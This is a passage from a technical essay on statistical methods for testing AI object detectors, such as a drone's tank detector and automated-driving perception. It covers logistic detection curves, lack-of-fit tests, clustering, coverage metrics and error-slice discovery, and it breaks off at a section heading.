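People who write these standards could fairly object that this evidence is irrelevant. An ODD defines, for a city or an insurer, when the car may drive itself, and it was never meant to explain every error within those limits. ISO 34503 states that no practical ODD will cover every attribute or occurrence of the place where the car operates. Finding the remaining weaknesses falls under SOTIF.

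The objection is sound. An ODD also has to consist of conditions that the car or its operator can monitor, so that the car can stop safely or hand over control when it leaves the domain. Sensors can measure rain and light, but triggers are often hard to monitor because the car doesn't recognize them. A printed pedestrian, for example, would no longer be a trigger if the car could reliably recognize it as a picture.

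Problems arise when people use the same list to judge whether a test is complete. ISO 34503 requires engineers to check how much of the ODD their test scenarios cover. This check is useful, and measures of combination coverage can make it more precise. But a test could cover all 2,520 combinations of rain, snow, light, cloud and road type without including a bus with a picture of a person on its side. Similarly, a commander can use "desert, clear sky, noon" to decide when to fly the drone, but that description can't show that the testers have found what makes the detector fail in those conditions.

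### Whether unknown triggers can be bounded

Testers cannot usefully limit the number of unknown triggers, but if they sample properly, they can put an upper limit on those triggers' combined effect on the accident rate. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from an association that develops standards for vehicle testing, describes the aim of SOTIF as making known scenarios safe and unknown unsafe scenarios sufficiently unlikely.

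Suppose hazardous events happen at random at an average rate of λ per kilometer. The probability of driving n kilometers without one is exp(−λn), which falls to 5 percent when λn is about 3. After n kilometers without an event, testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 3/n. To show that a car has fewer than one event per 100 million kilometers, they would need to drive 300 million kilometers without one. This limit on the rate covers events from all triggers, including those the testers haven't identified.

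Testers can also estimate what share of future dangerous errors will come from triggers they haven't seen yet. The *Good–Turing estimate*, from statistics, is the number of types that have appeared exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If engineers trace 200 dangerous errors to their triggers and 30 of those triggers have appeared only once, then about 15 percent of future dangerous errors should come from new triggers. Tracing each error to its trigger is the hard part of this method.

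The drone needs far less testing than a car because armies accept much higher miss rates. If a certain kind of net covers 1 percent of tanks and always makes the detector miss, a test with 100 independently sampled tanks has a 37 percent chance of including none with that net. With 299 tanks, the chance falls to 5 percent.

These limits apply only to the population the testers sampled and the version of the detector they tested. They also assume that triggers will keep appearing as often as before. This assumption is often reasonable on public roads over short periods, since advertisers don't choose their pictures to confuse cars. It fails in war when an enemy learns that a certain net hides tanks from the detector and puts that net on every tank.

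## Fitting detection probability to test factors and testing the fit

A limit on the overall miss rate doesn't give the detection probability for a particular cell, such as a tank in the desert at dusk, 3 km away. The drone's plan has 108 cells, and the testers will have few passes in most of them and none in some. They can fit one equation to all the hits and misses and use it to predict the detection probability in every cell. The reliability of these predictions depends on whether the equation matches the data and how much independent evidence the data contain, which testers often fail to check.

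### An equation for hits and misses

An equation like the one for detection range can give probabilities below 0 or above 1. Statisticians avoid this by fitting the logarithm of the odds, called the *logit*:

logit p = log(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.5 has a logit of 0, 0.9 has a logit of 2.2, and 0.1 has −2.2. *Logistic regression* sets the logit equal to an ordinary equation with main effects and interactions. Suppose the fit for a tank in the desert under a clear sky is

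logit p = 1.6 − 0.9x − 0.5t − 0.3xt

where x is −1, 0 or 1 for a range of 1, 2 or 3 km, and t is −1 at noon and 1 at dusk. (The numbers are invented.) The predicted detection probabilities are:

| | 1 km | 2 km | 3 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Dusk | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.48 |

Each extra kilometer multiplies the odds of detection by 0.55 at noon and by 0.30 at dusk. The equation also gives a probability for ranges with no test flights, such as 0.62 at 2.5 km at dusk.

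Part of the difference between noon and dusk would appear even without the interaction term. Lowering the logit by 1 reduces a probability of 0.95 to 0.88, but reduces 0.62 to 0.38. A factor that lowers the logit therefore lowers detection probability by more percentage points in cells where detection is already doubtful.

Maximum likelihood estimation finds the coefficients that make the observed hits and misses most probable. Other coefficients that make the data only slightly less probable are also plausible. Each plausible set gives a different detection-probability surface, and the spread of these surfaces in a cell gives the confidence interval there.

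Testers can estimate interactions only if they vary factors together. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) compares two plans for the same four factors. Changing one factor at a time, with 20 runs of each of 5 combinations, takes 100 runs and can't reveal any interaction. A full factorial design can reveal interactions in 96 runs, with 6 runs of each of 16 combinations. If the scatter is the same, its estimates of main effects also have standard errors about 35 percent smaller, because every run contributes to every estimate. Despite such advantages, *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) found that people who planned tests of AI systems made little use of experimental design.

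### Detection curves from crack inspection

Engineers who inspect aircraft and bridges for cracks have fitted such equations for decades. Their *probability-of-detection curve* gives the chance that an inspection finds a crack of a given size. The Pentagon's handbook on the method is *MIL-HDBK-1823A* (2009), and a civilian standard is *Standard Practice for Probability of Detection Analysis for Hit/Miss Data* (2023).

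The usual summary of a curve is the *90/95 value*, the crack size at which engineers can be 95 percent confident that the detection probability is at least 90 percent. At a single size, 29 hits in 29 independent tries would show this, because if the detection probability were 0.9, that result would occur only 4.7 percent of the time. A fitted curve also uses the results at neighboring sizes. For the drone, the equivalent would be the longest range at which the detector meets the 90/95 standard.

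*A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) notes that the usual detection probability curves leave out false alarms. A detector that reported a tank everywhere would have a perfect curve, so testers also have to give the false alarm rate at the confidence cutoff used for the curve.

Researchers have applied these curves to machine learning since at least *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2019). In *New Metric for Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Applied in Vision-Based Systems* (2022), Bakhshande, Ameyaw and colleagues replaced crack size with image brightness and contrast. They trained two classifiers, MobileNet V2 and ResNet18, on 11 kinds of object and tested whether they recognized an apple at 101 settings between 0 and 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. MobileNet V2 met the 90/95 standard at a brightness of 0.101 and ResNet18 at 0.121. ResNet18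 met the standard at a lower contrast, 0.085, compared with 0.130 for MobileNet V2.

The study shows how to do the analysis, but its confidence levels mean little. Each curve is fitted to 101 results, one per setting, apparently all from one picture of an apple. The 95 percent confidence level therefore can't cover variation between apples, and repeated runs wouldn't vary because classifiers are deterministic.

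The published fitted curves rise gradually, so hits and misses must have alternated as the picture got brighter. If a classifier had switched from wrong to right at a single brightness and stayed right, the best fit would have been a vertical step.

### A surface for a real detector

Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, fitted a detection surface to Faster R-CNN, which they had trained to find cracks in photographs of bridges. They used 239 images in which inspectors had marked the length of the crack on the steel. With crack length a in millimeters, resolution r in pixels per millimeter and natural logarithms, the fit was

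logit p = −3.446 + 0.881 log a + 1.058 log r

The detection probability for a crack 100 mm long is 47 percent at a resolution of 0.5 pixels per millimeter, 85 percent at 3 and 97 percent at 17. To test whether resolution belonged in the equation, the researchers compared the fit with and without it. The *likelihood-ratio statistic*, twice the gain in log-likelihood from including resolution, was 69.7. If resolution had no effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5 percent of the time.

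The two coefficients are close, so the probability depends mostly on a times r, the length of the crack in pixels. Pixels on target could have replaced both factors here with little loss.

Kompanets and colleagues also checked the shape of the surface by fitting a separate curve in each of four resolution bands, which takes eight coefficients instead of three. The mean squared difference between the outcome (1 or 0) and the predicted probability fell only from 0.101 to 0.097. A simple equation with two factors evidently described this detector's average performance about as well as a more flexible model.

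Two of the researchers' choices are reasons to be careful with the numbers. They set the confidence cutoff at 0.01 to avoid missing cracks, and at that cutoff 20 percent of images had a false detection. They also added copies of each image, shrunk by factors of 2 and 4, to fill the resolution bands. The three versions of a photograph aren't independent, so an analysis that treats them as if they were will produce intervals that are too narrow.

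The inspectors' marks are a bigger worry. Inspectors had already found and marked every crack in the sample, and some of the training images contain marks too. The detector may have learned to treat writing on steel as a sign of a crack. If so, the surface overstates how well the detector would find unmarked cracks, and no check on length and resolution would reveal this.

### A dip along a hedgerow

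A test can reveal a missing factor if the factor varies between cells and the testers compare the equation with the counts. Suppose the drone makes 40 independent passes in each of five range bins, coded from −2 for the nearest to 2 for the farthest. The fit is logit p = 1.15 − 0.81x. *Pearson's statistic* measures how far the counts are from the fit:

X² = Σ (observed − expected)² / [n p (1 − p)]

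Here n is the number of passes in a bin, p is the fitted probability, and the sum runs over the bins.

| Range bin | Detections in 40 passes | Expected from the fit | Contribution to X² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 38 | 37.6 | 0.1 |
| −1 | 37 | 35.1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 22 | 30.4 | 9.6 |
| 1 | 33 | 23.4 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 15.4 | 1.2 |

The total is about 21. Five bins minus two fitted coefficients leave 3 degrees of freedom, for which the 5 percent limit is 7.81. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the mismatch, which is called *lack of fit*.

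The detector found the tank in only 55 percent of the passes in the third bin, but the model's 95 percent interval for that bin would run from 68 to 82 percent. Range clearly matters, since its slope of −0.81 has a standard error of 0.14, so a report that gave only the coefficients would look convincing despite this misfit.

When the testers check a map, they find that the third bin lay along a hedgerow. They couldn't have singled out that bin from the table alone, because the third and fourth bins contribute about equally to the total. The low count in the third bin pulls the whole curve down, which makes the fourth bin look surprisingly good. Adding a squared term in range, the usual first remedy, barely changes the result. X² stays at about 21, and the limit falls to 5.99. If the testers instead leave out the third bin and fit a curve with a squared term to the other four, the curve fits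 well and predicts a detection probability of about 93 percent in the third. By that estimate, the detector lost about 15 of the 40 detections because of the hedgerow.

With only 8 passes in each bin and about the same shares of hits, X² would have been around 4.3, well below the limit, and the dip would have been dismissed as noise. Covering more cells instead of repeating runs, as DOT&E advises, therefore makes it easier to miss any dependence of the detector on factors that nobody has listed.

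If every pass had a different range, there would be no repeats, and Pearson's statistic calculated pass by pass would no longer have a known limiting distribution. The testers could still group neighboring ranges, or plot the differences between outcomes and predictions against location, flight number and anything else they had recorded.

The test shows that the equation is wrong, but not that the hedgerow is the reason. Range and hedgerow changed together, as vehicle and grass probably did in the MSTAR radar images, so another 40 passes over the same spot wouldn't separate their effects. To do that, the testers would have to fly past the hedgerow at other ranges and over open ground at the middle range.

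### How many passes are in 1,200 frames

Pearson's test and the confidence intervals both assume that the trials are independent, and frames from one pass are not. Suppose a test yields 1,200 frames from 60 passes of 20 frames each. The outcomes of two frames from the same pass have a correlation of 0.3. The *design effect* is the factor by which this clustering multiplies the variance of an average:

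design effect = 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3 = 6.7

The 1,200 frames contain as much information as about 179 independent ones. With a detection probability of 0.85, the standard error is 0.027, compared with 0.010 if all the frames were independent. An analyst who ignores the clustering gets a 95 percent interval from 83 to 87 percent and concludes that the detector meets a requirement of 80 percent. The correct interval runs from 79.8 to 90.2 percent, which includes values just below the requirement.

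A faster camera would hardly help, because 60 passes can't provide more information than 60/0.3 = 200 independent frames, however many frames each pass supplies. Flying 120 passes instead of 60 would double the effective sample.

Clustering can also make an equation appear to fit worse than it does. If the 40 trials in each range bin had been frames from two such passes, the testers would have to divide X² by 6.7. The result, about 3.2, would be no evidence against the equation.

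A simple remedy is to resample whole clusters. The analyst draws passes at random, with replacement, recalculates the detection probability and repeats this many times. The spread of the results gives a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty. *Occlusion for Free* (2026), a study of partly hidden pedestrians in street scenes, resamples people instead of frames. At distances of 5 to 10 meters, its 26 detections of heavily hidden pedestrians came from only 10 people, so the interval there is wide.

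*Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (Feng and Zhou, 2026) shows how much the choice can matter. Feng and Zhou compared a detector for an ordinary camera with detectors for an *event camera*, which reports changes in brightness at each pixel instead of taking full pictures. They fitted a logistic equation to predict whether each detector found each of 52,211 objects in recordings from a moving car. The table gives the change in the logit when a predictor rises by one standard deviation.

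| | Ordinary camera | Event cameras (two detectors) |
|---|---|---|
| Size in the image | +1.7 to +1.9 | +1.7 to +1.9 |
| Apparent speed | −0.60 | −0.36 and −0.42 |
| Brightness of the frame | +0.30 | +0.08 to +0.09 |

The 95 percent intervals for all these figures are narrower than ±0.04, which is plausible only if the objects are independent. The objects came from 24 recordings labeled 30 times a second, so one car could count as many objects. For overall accuracy, Feng and Zhou resampled the 24 recordings instead. In good light, the best event detector's average precision was 2.3 points higher than the ordinary detector's, with an interval from −3.1 to 9.8.

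Their equation also has no interaction terms, although the data suggest that it needs one. These are the percentages of medium-sized objects that the best event detector found:

| | Nearly still | Faster than 20 pixels per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Low light | 66 | 60 |
| Good light | 83 | 39 |

Good light was associated with more detections of still objects and fewer of fast ones. A single coefficient for brightness averages these opposite effects and can be close to zero even if light matters a lot. The reversal may not be real, because the 39 percent figure comes from only 114 objects and the dark and bright scenes were filmed in different places. Adding the product of speed and brightness to the equation would have tested for the reversal.

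### Differences between sites

Passes at one site share its soil, plants and buildings, so sites are clusters too. *MIL-HDBK-1823A* gives an example from real engine inspections, in which analysts pooled hit-or-miss results from four disks and obtained a 90/95 value of 132 mils (thousandths of an inch). But the disks had very different detection curves, and the average represented none of them. When the analysts allowed for differences between disks, the average curve stayed the same, but the 90/95 value rose to 788 mils. The 132-mil value reflects only how well the analysts knew the average of these four inspections. Users want to know what to expect from the next inspection, so they need the 788-mil value.

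For the drone, a *random site effect* does the same job. The testers add a term to the equation:

logit p = β₀ + β₁x + … + u

The term u has one value for each site, and the testers assume these values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Suppose the detection probability at a typical site is 85 percent and σ is 1. The probability would then be below about 52 percent at one site in twenty. An army that fights at one site at a time may care more about that figure than about the average.

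Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, fitted a model of this kind to people. Five inspectors looked twice at simulated X-ray images of welds with 105 cracks. The model gives each inspection a threshold, the depth at which the inspector would just detect that crack, and splits the variation in thresholds by source:

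| Source of variation | Standard deviation (microns) |
|---|---|
| Differences between cracks | 14.85 |
| Differences between inspectors | 4.12 |
| Particular pairs of crack and inspector | 0.78 |
| Repeat inspections of one crack by one inspector | 2.09 |

Differences between cracks accounted for about 91 percent of the total variance. Crack depth was the only named factor in the model, so most of the variation that depth did not explain came from other properties of the crack and its surroundings, such as its width and the thickness of the weld. Having the same people inspect the same cracks again would have added very little information about new cracks.

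The study also shows that differences between groups are hard to estimate from only a few groups. With five inspectors, the 95 percent interval for the standard deviation between inspectors ran from 1.64 to 16.05 microns. A drone test at five sites would leave σ about as uncertain, which would make any statement about the worst site in twenty uncertain too.

Random effects correct the intervals and give a realistic spread of detection probabilities for a new site. They can't identify which new site will be bad, because a site's effect, u, is unknown until someone tests there. They also fail if each range bin has its own site, as in the hedgerow test, because the equation then can't separate the effect of the site from the effect of range.

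A cruder remedy treats the extra scatter as *overdispersion*, meaning that the counts vary more than independent trials would. In the hedgerow test, X² divided by its degrees of freedom is about 7. Multiplying every standard error by the square root of 7 widens the interval for the third bin from 68–82 percent to roughly 53–90 percent, which includes the observed 55 percent. But the prediction is still 76 percent, and the intervals for the open ground also widen, although the detector had no unusual trouble there.

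A *Gaussian-process surface* has no fixed equation and assumes only that cells with similar factor values have similar logits. One common choice sets the correlation between two cells to exp(−h²/2ℓ²), where h is the distance between them and ℓ is a length that software estimates from the data. The surface can bend to fit the counts, and its intervals widen far from any tested point. It works well when performance depends on range in a complicated way. But in the hedgerow test, it would attribute the dip to range and predict another dip at the same range in a desert without hedges.

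### The guidebook's argument against interpolation

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) doubts that this kind of analysis suits learned models. It argues that experimental design, which measures performance at chosen points and interpolates between them, assumes that performance changes continuously and that the scatter at the tested points limits the interpolation error. Learned models don't necessarily respond smoothly, according to the guidebook, so the method tends to overestimate how predictable they are and to miss their worst behavior.

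Physical systems have abrupt changes too, but engineers usually know where to expect them. An aircraft's performance can change rapidly near the speed of sound, so testers can add runs there. The guidebook says that for most machine learning, no theory predicts where such changes will occur. Unacceptable performance may occur "intermittently throughout the parameter space of interest" rather than at the edges of the tested conditions.

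The argument is right for single images. In one small example, two classifiers apparently stopped recognizing an apple and then recognized it again as the picture got brighter. Some networks also change their answer after a one-pixel shift.

The average detection rate can fall gradually with range even when the detector loses each tank abruptly. Suppose the detector loses each tank at a different range, and these ranges are normally distributed around 2 km with a standard deviation of 400 meters. The record for any one tank is a step from 1 to 0, but the share of tanks detected falls from 84 percent at 1.6 km to 50 percent at 2 km and 16 percent at 2.4 km.

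The weld inspections follow this pattern. Xia and colleagues estimate that one inspector's chance of finding one particular crack would rise from 10 to 90 percent over about 5 microns of crack depth. Averaged over cracks and inspectors, the same rise takes about 40 microns. The averaging works the same way for neural networks as for people. Bergstrom's finding that detectors' scores change fairly smoothly with blur and noise is also consistent with this pattern.

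The guidebook says that traditional experimental design may be able to describe average performance. Its objection is mainly about worst cases, which call for a deliberate search. So its disagreement with a tester who only wants cell averages is smaller than it first appears.

Interpolating between bins is still risky, because averages can also jump when the mix of images changes abruptly, as it did at the hedgerow. Had the testers skipped the third bin, their interpolation there would have been about 38 points too high, and they could not have detected the error from the scatter in the other four bins. Gaps in training data can have a similar effect. Shaya's radar network, for example, did worse between its two training angles than at either of them.

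The guidebook is therefore right that scatter at the tested points doesn't put a bound on the error between those points. This is also true for radars, but the radar range equation gives engineers a reason to expect a smooth curve.

Testers can measure the interpolation error by flying passes in some cells, leaving those results out of the fit, and comparing the detection counts with the predictions. With 20 such cells and 40 independent passes in each, X² should be around 20 if the surface is right, or slightly higher because the predictions are also uncertain. A value far above 31, the 5 percent limit, would mean that the surface fails between the points used to fit it. If the army plans to use the drone elsewhere, some of the withheld cells should be at sites not used in the fit.

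## Finding and measuring the factors that no list names

When results in withheld cells disagree with a fitted surface, testers know that their list of factors is incomplete, but not which factors are missing. Random site effects widen the intervals without identifying the cause. Annotators can record what looks unusual in each image, as they did for ImageNet-X, and engineers can think through possible triggering conditions, but these methods find only what people notice or imagine. Testers can also count the combinations of conditions in their data, measure image properties directly, have software group the errors, or use each result to choose the next test.

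### Counting combinations

A detector can fail on a combination of two conditions that never occurred together in training, even if each was common. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) gives the example of a classifier of huskies and wolves that had learned to recognize snow instead, because its training images lacked combinations such as huskies in snow.

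*Combinatorial coverage* is the share of all possible combinations of t attribute values that appear at least once in a dataset. Lanus and Freeman (2025), in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*, show the calculation with four animals:

| Animal | Hair | Live birth | Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | No | Yes | Ocean |
| Wolf | Yes | Yes | Woods |
| Otter | Yes | Yes | Ocean |
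| Owl | No | No | Woods |

Three attributes form three pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, which makes 12 combinations. The table contains 10 of them, so its coverage for t = 2 is 10/12, or 0.83. It lacks an animal with hair that lays eggs, such as a platypus, and an ocean animal that lays eggs, such as a cod.

The drone's five factors have 67 such pairs of levels, and nine well-chosen images can include them all. Covering every pair is a weak requirement, because those nine images would leave 99 of the 108 cells empty and give no information about variation within a cell.

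To compare two datasets, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, defined a version based on set differences:

SDCC(T, S) = (combinations in T that are absent from S) / (combinations in T)

If S is the training data and T comes from a new site, a value of 0 means the training data contain every combination found at the site. Testers can calculate the value without running the detector.

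The best-known example, which concerns aircraft in California, comes from SERC's *Certification in Operational Environments* (2020), a set of slides from a federally funded research center. A network trained on images from Southern California did significantly worse in Northern California, but a network trained in the north had no such drop in the south. The northern images contained 98 percent of the southern combinations, while the southern images contained only 88 percent of the northern ones. The northern dataset had better coverage despite being less than half as large (about 10,000 images against 22,000), so the number of images was a poor guide to coverage. Still, this is only one pair of regions, and a random guess would have had a 50 percent chance of predicting which network would do worse in the other region.

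In an earlier paper also titled *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image with four factors: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how much ink it contains, and a "region". The region came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. As the rotation increased from 0 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell from 99 to 17 percent, and the share of training combinations missing from the rotated images rose from 0 to 28 percent.

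Without the region factor, coverage had no correlation with error, because rotating a digit hardly changes its ink or its loop. Coverage could predict the errors only when the list included a factor that changes with rotation. The direction of the comparison also mattered. The share of the rotated images' combinations that were missing from the training data stayed between 5 and 10 percent at every angle from 15 to 90 degrees, and this is the share a tester would naturally check before using a detector somewhere new.

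Coverage was more useful for sorting individual images. At 30 degrees, the network recognized 76 percent of the images whose combinations all appeared in training and 51 percent of the images with a new combination. But only 375 of the 10,000 images contained a new combination, so a tester who examined only those would have found about 7 percent of the errors.

*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) changes the attributes to try to make coverage more informative. Recorded attributes often vary in ways unrelated to an item's class. *Metric learning* transforms the data so that items of the same class lie close together and those of different classes lie far apart. Dividing the transformed axes into bins then separates items that differ in ways relevant to the classifier.

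The researchers measured how well coverage distinguished correctly classified items from errors in six small datasets, none of which consisted of images, using combinations of two, three and four values. The version with metric learning did better in 10 of the 18 cases, about the same in 5 and worse in all 3 cases from a dataset on rice grains. The comparison favors metric learning, because the researchers learned the transformations from all the data, including the test items, and counted the best of three methods in each case. A small set of errors will also contain fewer combinations than a large set of correct answers, whatever caused the errors, so part of the measured difference between the two sets may come from size alone.

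Coverage of irrelevant attributes can mislead, so Lanus and colleagues also tested which attributes matter in satellite images of aircraft. They left one combination out of the training images, retrained the detector from scratch with the same number of images, and compared its performance on test images with and without that combination. The biome (the type of natural region) and the hour of day had the clearest effects, with p-values below 0.003 for both precision and recall. The evidence for an effect of season was weak, with p-values of 0.04 for recall and 0.15 for precision among ten comparisons. The camera's angle from the vertical had no detectable effect. These results support keeping terrain and time of day in the drone's plan. The method can test only recorded attributes, and it requires the training data and many rounds of retraining, so the developer would probably have to run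 it.

### Measuring the images

Testers can calculate some properties of an image directly and add them to the record of each pass. Statisticians call such a measurement a *covariate*.

| Covariate | How to measure it | Can testers set it in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent size | Pixels inside the annotated box | Mostly, through range and lens |
| Local contrast | Difference in brightness between the target and the ground just around it | Partly, through paint, time of day and choice of ground |
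| Clutter | Average variation in brightness within nearby patches about the size of the target | Partly, through the choice of location |
| Similarity to training images | Distance to the nearest training images in a network's features | No, they can calculate it only after taking the image |

Contrast and clutter should be measured in the area around the target, because a distant tank covers too few pixels to affect whole-image measures like those in Salvi and colleagues' monitors.

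Similarity to training images can reveal gaps that don't show up in the labels. *Coverage*, a page in the documentation of the data-testing toolkit DataEval, describes a dataset with plenty of cows but only one or two on beaches. The usual label checks would find nothing wrong, but the beach images would stand out because few others resemble them. Testers need access to the training images for this, and how useful the measure is depends on the network they use to calculate it, as it did with ImageNet-OOC1k.

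Once the testers have measured a covariate, they can add it to the logistic equation as another term. In the hedgerow test, a clutter score for each pass would let the equation predict fewer detections along the hedgerow without bending the whole range curve. Clutter would also vary a little between passes over open ground. If the detector also missed more tanks on the more cluttered of those passes, clutter would explain the dip better than range.

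Covariates can also hide the effect of a factor. Suppose haze lowers the logit by 1.0 in an equation with no contrast term. Because haze does most of its harm by reducing contrast, its coefficient might shrink to −0.1 once contrast is added. A reader who saw only the second equation would wrongly conclude that haze hardly matters. Testers should fit both equations, the first to predict detection in haze and the second to find out how haze causes misses.

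Testers can turn a covariate they have only observed into a factor in the next trial. They can fly over several areas before placing the tank, measure the clutter in each, and then park the tank at places with low, medium and high scores. Local contrast is harder to use this way because it depends on the vehicle as well as the ground. It also can't help an operator tell whether the detector has missed a tank, because calculating it requires knowing where the tank is.

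No published study seems to have fitted a logistic equation for a military detector that includes local contrast, clutter and similarity to training images, so nobody outside the armed forces knows how much of the within-cell variation these factors would explain.

### Grouping the errors

Someone has to think of a covariate before anyone can measure it. *Slice discovery* methods instead start from the model's errors and search for properties they have in common. A *slice* is a group of images that share some property.

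*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that finds groups of images on which a model does poorly and describes them in words. A network trained on images and captions first converts each image into a list of numbers, similar to the list it would produce for a matching text. Software then clusters the images by these numbers, the model's predictions and the true labels, so that the images in a cluster look alike and tend to have the same kind of error. Finally, the software searches for the text whose numbers best match each cluster. In 1,235 test cases with known weak groups, *Domino* found the group in 36 percent, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced the group's exact name in 35 percent.

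In practice nobody knows the weak groups beforehand, so people have to judge whether a cluster represents a real weak group. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed clusters of photographs to 15 computer science students and asked them to describe where a model did badly. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy on a larger sample of photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if this accuracy was at least 20 points below the model's average for that kind of object.

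| Photographs shown | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| Clusters from PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Clusters from Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. Students' descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were no more likely to be correct than descriptions based on clusters overall (60 percent compared with 61 percent). Three students saw each cluster, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the clusters.

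A neat cluster from these tools can mislead because it contains only errors. Suppose a detector misses 5 percent of tanks everywhere, and 400 of the tanks in a test are in shade. It will miss about 20 of those. Software that looks for similar errors may group these 20 images, and anyone who sees them may conclude that the detector can't find tanks in shade, even though it found the other 380.

More recent methods describe a possible weakness first and then check it against both hits and misses. In *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night", and then adds more based on captions of the actual images. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, gives each object a score from 0 to 1 for how well it fits a condition, and this score serves as a measured covariate. The method keeps the condition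 only if the error rate rises with the score.

The researchers tested the method on the errors of four detectors, which experts had sorted into 21 groups. It reported 102 conditions, of which 74 percent matched one of the experts' groups, and together they covered 90 percent of the groups. An older approach, *HiBug2* (2025), labels objects with tags and searches for tag combinations that have many errors. It reported 3,666 combinations, of which 36 percent matched. Tags are bad at describing relationships, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person or a dumpster that looks like a truck.

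The 74 percent is probably higher than testers should expect in the field. The researchers removed every error that didn't fit one of the experts' groups, so the data contained none of the miscellaneous errors that can form false patterns. They also used the same language model to propose conditions and to judge whether the results matched. The evidence from retraining is more convincing. When Zhang and colleagues gave extra weight to images of bicycles partly hidden by people, a detector's mAP for bicycles rose from 0.272 to 0.336, compared with 0.286 after ordinary retraining on bicycle images.

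A description can fit a group perfectly and still be wrong about why the model fails. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to methods that take their descriptions from an outside language model. It instead studies networks that first predict named concepts, such as "dark skin" in a photograph of a skin lesion, and base their final answer on those concepts alone. Changing one concept at a time shows which of them causes an error. However, the method requires this type of network, and it usually also needs training images that people have labelled with a list of concepts, so someone must still decide what to put on the list.

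*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) argues that even imperfect descriptions are useful, because without them developers can't tell which new images to collect.

### Confirming a group on fresh images

With thousands of candidate groups, some will have high error rates by chance. If none of HiBug2's 3,666 combinations had any real effect, a test at the 5 percent level would still flag about 183 of them.

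Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, illustrate the problem using a language model's answers to questions from one benchmark, which they split into two parts. In the first part, 20 of 34 candidate properties, such as text length, were associated with a difference of at least 10 points in the error rate. The researchers then shuffled each property's labels among the questions to see how large a difference chance could produce. Only one property's difference exceeded that level, and it shrank from 36 points in the first part to 5 in the second.

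A group that fails such a check may still be real. With the 115 to 160 questions in their tests, the procedure would have confirmed a true 15-point difference less than 10 percent of the time.

For the drone, testers should write down a group's description before they collect new images, then score every image that fits it, including those in which the detector found the tank. They would need about 250 independent passes in shade and 250 in the open to have an 80 percent chance of a significant result if shade raises the miss rate from 15 to 25 percent. It makes sense to check archived images first. Tools such as *VISLIX* (2025), which lets people explore a detector's weak groups visually and search in ordinary language, can help testers find counterexamples before they pay for flights.

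### Letting each result choose the next test

In a *sequential* test, the results so far determine what to try next. Seif, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Fidelity Testing and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, used this approach to check whether a YOLOv8 detector met a list of requirements in a simulated roundabout, such as working in rain or with a quarter of the view blocked. They measured their uncertainty about each requirement by its *entropy*:

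H = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

P is the current probability that the detector meets the requirement. H measures the uncertainty, and is 1 when P is 50 percent and falls toward 0 as P approaches 0 or 100 percent. After each test, the program updated P and chose the next test by weighing the expected drop in uncertainty against the cost. It stopped when H was below 0.01, which means P was above 99.9 percent or below 0.1 percent. The researchers report a 41 percent reduction in cost.

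Other programs search for failures. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026), a program learned by trial and error to write questions about images that a model would get wrong. It found 126 failures, while the best alternative found 109. It also tested 11 skills that no other method had tested.

*VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) gives a simple rule for balancing known weaknesses against unexplored ones. The program takes its next image from source s with a probability proportional to

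0.35/N + 0.65 r

where N is the number of sources and r is the failure rate so far in source s. The first term ensures that no source drops out of the search after a few good results. The researchers started the search with a list of suspected weaknesses, and it also found types of failure that no entry covered, including gibberish arithmetic.

Applying this rule to the drone shows why the failure rate in a search is a poor estimate of the failure rate in service. Suppose the testers have four sites, and the detector misses 5, 5, 10 and 40 percent of the tanks at them, respectively. If the army will use the drone equally at all four, the overall miss rate is 15 percent. Once the program has learned these rates, it will take 47 percent of its images from the worst site and only 16 percent from each of the two best. The detector will then miss 22 percent of the tanks in the search, although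 the detector itself is no worse.

The testers can correct for this if they know how likely the program was to choose each image. They give more weight to images from sites that the search rarely sampled and less to those from the worst site, which brings the estimate back to about 15 percent. This works only if every part of the population had some chance of being selected. Many searches, such as the evolutionary program that looked for missed pedestrians, create scenarios whose frequency on real roads is unknown, so weighting their results can't give a miss rate. The testers then need a separate random sample to estimate it.

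### What an extra factor costs

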